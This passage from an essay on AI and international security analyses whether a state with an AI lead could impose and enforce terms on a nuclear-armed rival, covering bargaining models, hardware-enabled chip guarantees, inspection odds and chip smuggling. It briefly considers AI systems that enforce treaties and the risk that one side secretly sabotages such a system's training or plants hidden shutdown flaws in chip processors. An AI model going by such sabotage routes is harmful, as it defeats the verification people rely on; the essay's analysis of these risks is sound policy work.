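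Before terms can enforce themselves, the leader has to get the other side to accept them. In Fearon's model, the leader's threat to fight for more is credible only if war would be worth more to it than the share it already holds. Suppose the two sides start with equal shares of a stake worth 1, and nuclear retaliation would do 0.6 of damage to the leader. Even if the leader were certain to win, war would be worth only 0.4 to it, less than the 0.5 it already has, so its rival can refuse the terms. In this example, the threat would be credible only if the AI lead reduced the damage from retaliation below 0.5.

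Patell and Guest similarly argue that a decisive advantage would require meeting many demanding technical conditions, citing work by Coates, by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and by others. Coates concludes that even the only country with powerful AI would be unlikely to gain such an advantage.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding the conditions are. Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear warheads, and the leader can destroy or intercept each one with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

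$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\ \text{percent}$$

To cut that chance to 5 percent, the leader would need about a 99.97 percent probability of stopping each warhead. It could not test the whole system in advance, and the rival would keep changing its defences.

Fearon applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people) in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that such AI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. A nuclear state could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. So even a state with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade it.

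In another chapter, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it may attack first. Nuclear weapons therefore let the weaker side refuse terms only as long as both sides expect the weapons to keep working.

An AI leader could still put pressure on a nuclear-armed rival by withholding chips, AI services or trade, and might obtain some terms that way. But the rival would not concede more than those benefits were worth to it, and would have less reason to comply once it could make its own chips or buy AI elsewhere.

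### Three paths for the gap

Suppose the AI leader has enough of an advantage to impose terms anyway. Its chance of winning a confrontation is 0.8, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the fighting would stay well short of nuclear war. As in the earlier example, the leader could dictate terms that give it 0.88 of what is at stake or accept a more moderate 0.75. The invented figures below show how long each settlement stays inside the bargaining range if the leader's chance of winning each year rises by two percentage points, stays the same, or falls by two points.

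| Path of the gap | Dictated terms (0.88) | Moderate terms (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 9 years, until the leader would gain by fighting | 2.5 years, until the leader would gain by fighting |
| Steady | No limit | No limit |
| Closing | 1 year, until the weaker side would gain by fighting | 7.5 years, until the weaker side would gain by fighting |

When the gap grows, the weaker side never gains by revolting, as the argument predicts. It could expect 0.1 from fighting at the start and nothing five years later, so it would be better off with either settlement. But neither settlement lasts, because the leader becomes strong enough to demand more than either gives it. After ten years the leader is certain to win, and its rival can keep at most a tenth of what is at stake. There may be no war, since the weaker side would rather concede than fight, but it would face a series of new demands.

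A growing gap therefore deters the weaker side from breaking the terms, but it tempts the leader to rewrite them. If the weaker side can see that the leader will do this later, it has less reason to accept the terms now. This is a commitment problem with the positions reversed, because the stronger side is the one that can't credibly promise to be satisfied with what it has.

Dictated terms last longer than moderate ones if the gap grows, but only because they have already given the leader most of what it could later demand. A leader that doesn't know whether the gap will grow or close could choose terms that match the present balance. A share of 0.8 would hold for five years on either path, while each of the other settlements would fail within three years on one of the two.

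AI might also move the balance much faster than two points a year. At ten points a year, every period in the table would be a fifth as long, and the dictated terms would last about ten weeks if the gap were closing.

### Enforcement by AI systems

AI could make monitoring cheaper by searching satellite images and trade records for hidden data centres. AI chips could also report on their own use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or block a forbidden use.

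Both sides would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own version, with every chip carrying both and shutting down if their outputs differ. If the leader imposed the system, it might build the processor alone, and its rival would have good reason to fear that the processor hid a way to switch off the rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie mention a similar danger, that a bloc could design a processor for its rival with deliberate flaws and then exploit them.

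Inspectors would also have to look for chips with sabotaged processors. If they thoroughly tested one finished device in every thousand, their chance of finding at least one of $n$ compromised devices would be

$$1-0.999^{n}$$

The chance of detection is 0.1 percent for a single compromised device, about 63 percent for 1,000, and above 99 percent for 5,000. A state would need many such devices to train a powerful model in secret, so inspectors would probably catch it. But Aarne and Petrie note that a state might need only one to copy a powerful model and take it outside the system. They propose other safeguards, such as tracking every chip from the factory, so a cheater would have to get past more than this test.

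Civilian and military uses of computers can also look the same from outside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argue that inspectors of military AI would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. A nuclear state would be especially reluctant to allow this, because the same access might show the AI leader how to find its missiles.

Forethought considers a more ambitious idea for early deals, a military force run by AI systems that both sides have designed. Unlike a government, such a system might follow the same rules indefinitely. If it worked, it would restrain the leader as well as the weaker side, removing the temptation that a growing gap creates.

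The main difficulty is that nobody can yet reliably predict how an AI system will behave by inspecting it, and one side might secretly sabotage its training. Any tool for checking the system would need checking too. The leader would also have to give up its freedom to demand more when that freedom was most valuable. If the leader instead built a system that enforced only its own terms, it would lock in whatever its government wanted at the time, including mistakes that a later government might want to correct.

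### What could fail under a permanent gap

Even if the AI lead were permanent, someone would have to decide to punish violations. France and Britain knew in 1936 that German troops had entered the Rhineland, but did not use force. Better monitoring wouldn't have changed that, although easier and safer ways to punish violations might have.

A new government in the leading state may simply care less about the terms. Suppose the chance that an election brings in a government that stops enforcing them is 10 percent. The chance that enforcement survives ten elections is then

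$$0.9^{10}\approx 35\ \text{percent}$$

American policy on chips already changes over time. The November 2026 rule, for example, restored licence requirements for several groups of countries.

The leader also depends on its allies. One company in Taiwan makes most of the chips in American AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI, and Anthropic credits the American lead partly to Japanese, South Korean and Dutch companies. Any of these countries might decide that selling to China is worth more than enforcing American terms. Economic interests divided the victors of 1919 in a similar way.

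Experience with chip controls suggests how much a determined state can cheat. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. These estimates exclude computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The leader's own companies may also profit from ignoring violations.

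The AI systems that watch for violations could also make mistakes. Suppose that each year they check 5,000 sites that comply with the terms and two that don't. If they flag both violating sites and one in 500 of the compliant ones, ten of their twelve alarms will be false. Each false alarm could start a confrontation with a nuclear state, but a leader that ignored most alarms to avoid this would make it easier for its rival to cheat.

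Many violations would also be too small to justify a war. If the leader would lose the equivalent of 0.6 of what is at stake by fighting, it will not start a war over a few hidden data centres. Its rival could break the terms a little at a time, as Germany did with its coal deliveries, unless the leader had smaller penalties that it was willing to use repeatedly.

### Obedience and acceptance

A state obeys imposed terms if it keeps them only because it expects to lose by breaking them, and accepts them if it would keep them even when it could safely break them. Outside observers can't tell obedience from acceptance until power shifts. The events of 1989 suggest that East Germany had mostly obeyed Soviet terms, while West Germany had accepted its place in NATO.

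A permanent AI lead could at best secure obedience. It would also make acceptance hard to detect, because the weaker side would never be free to leave. The leader couldn't tell whether it was safe to relax its controls, so it might keep them long after they were needed. Those controls could then become a grievance of their own, as foreign courts did in China.

A leader that wanted to know whether its rival accepted the terms would have to relax some of them while it could still restore them. The Allies did this when they reduced their occupation of France in stages after 1815.
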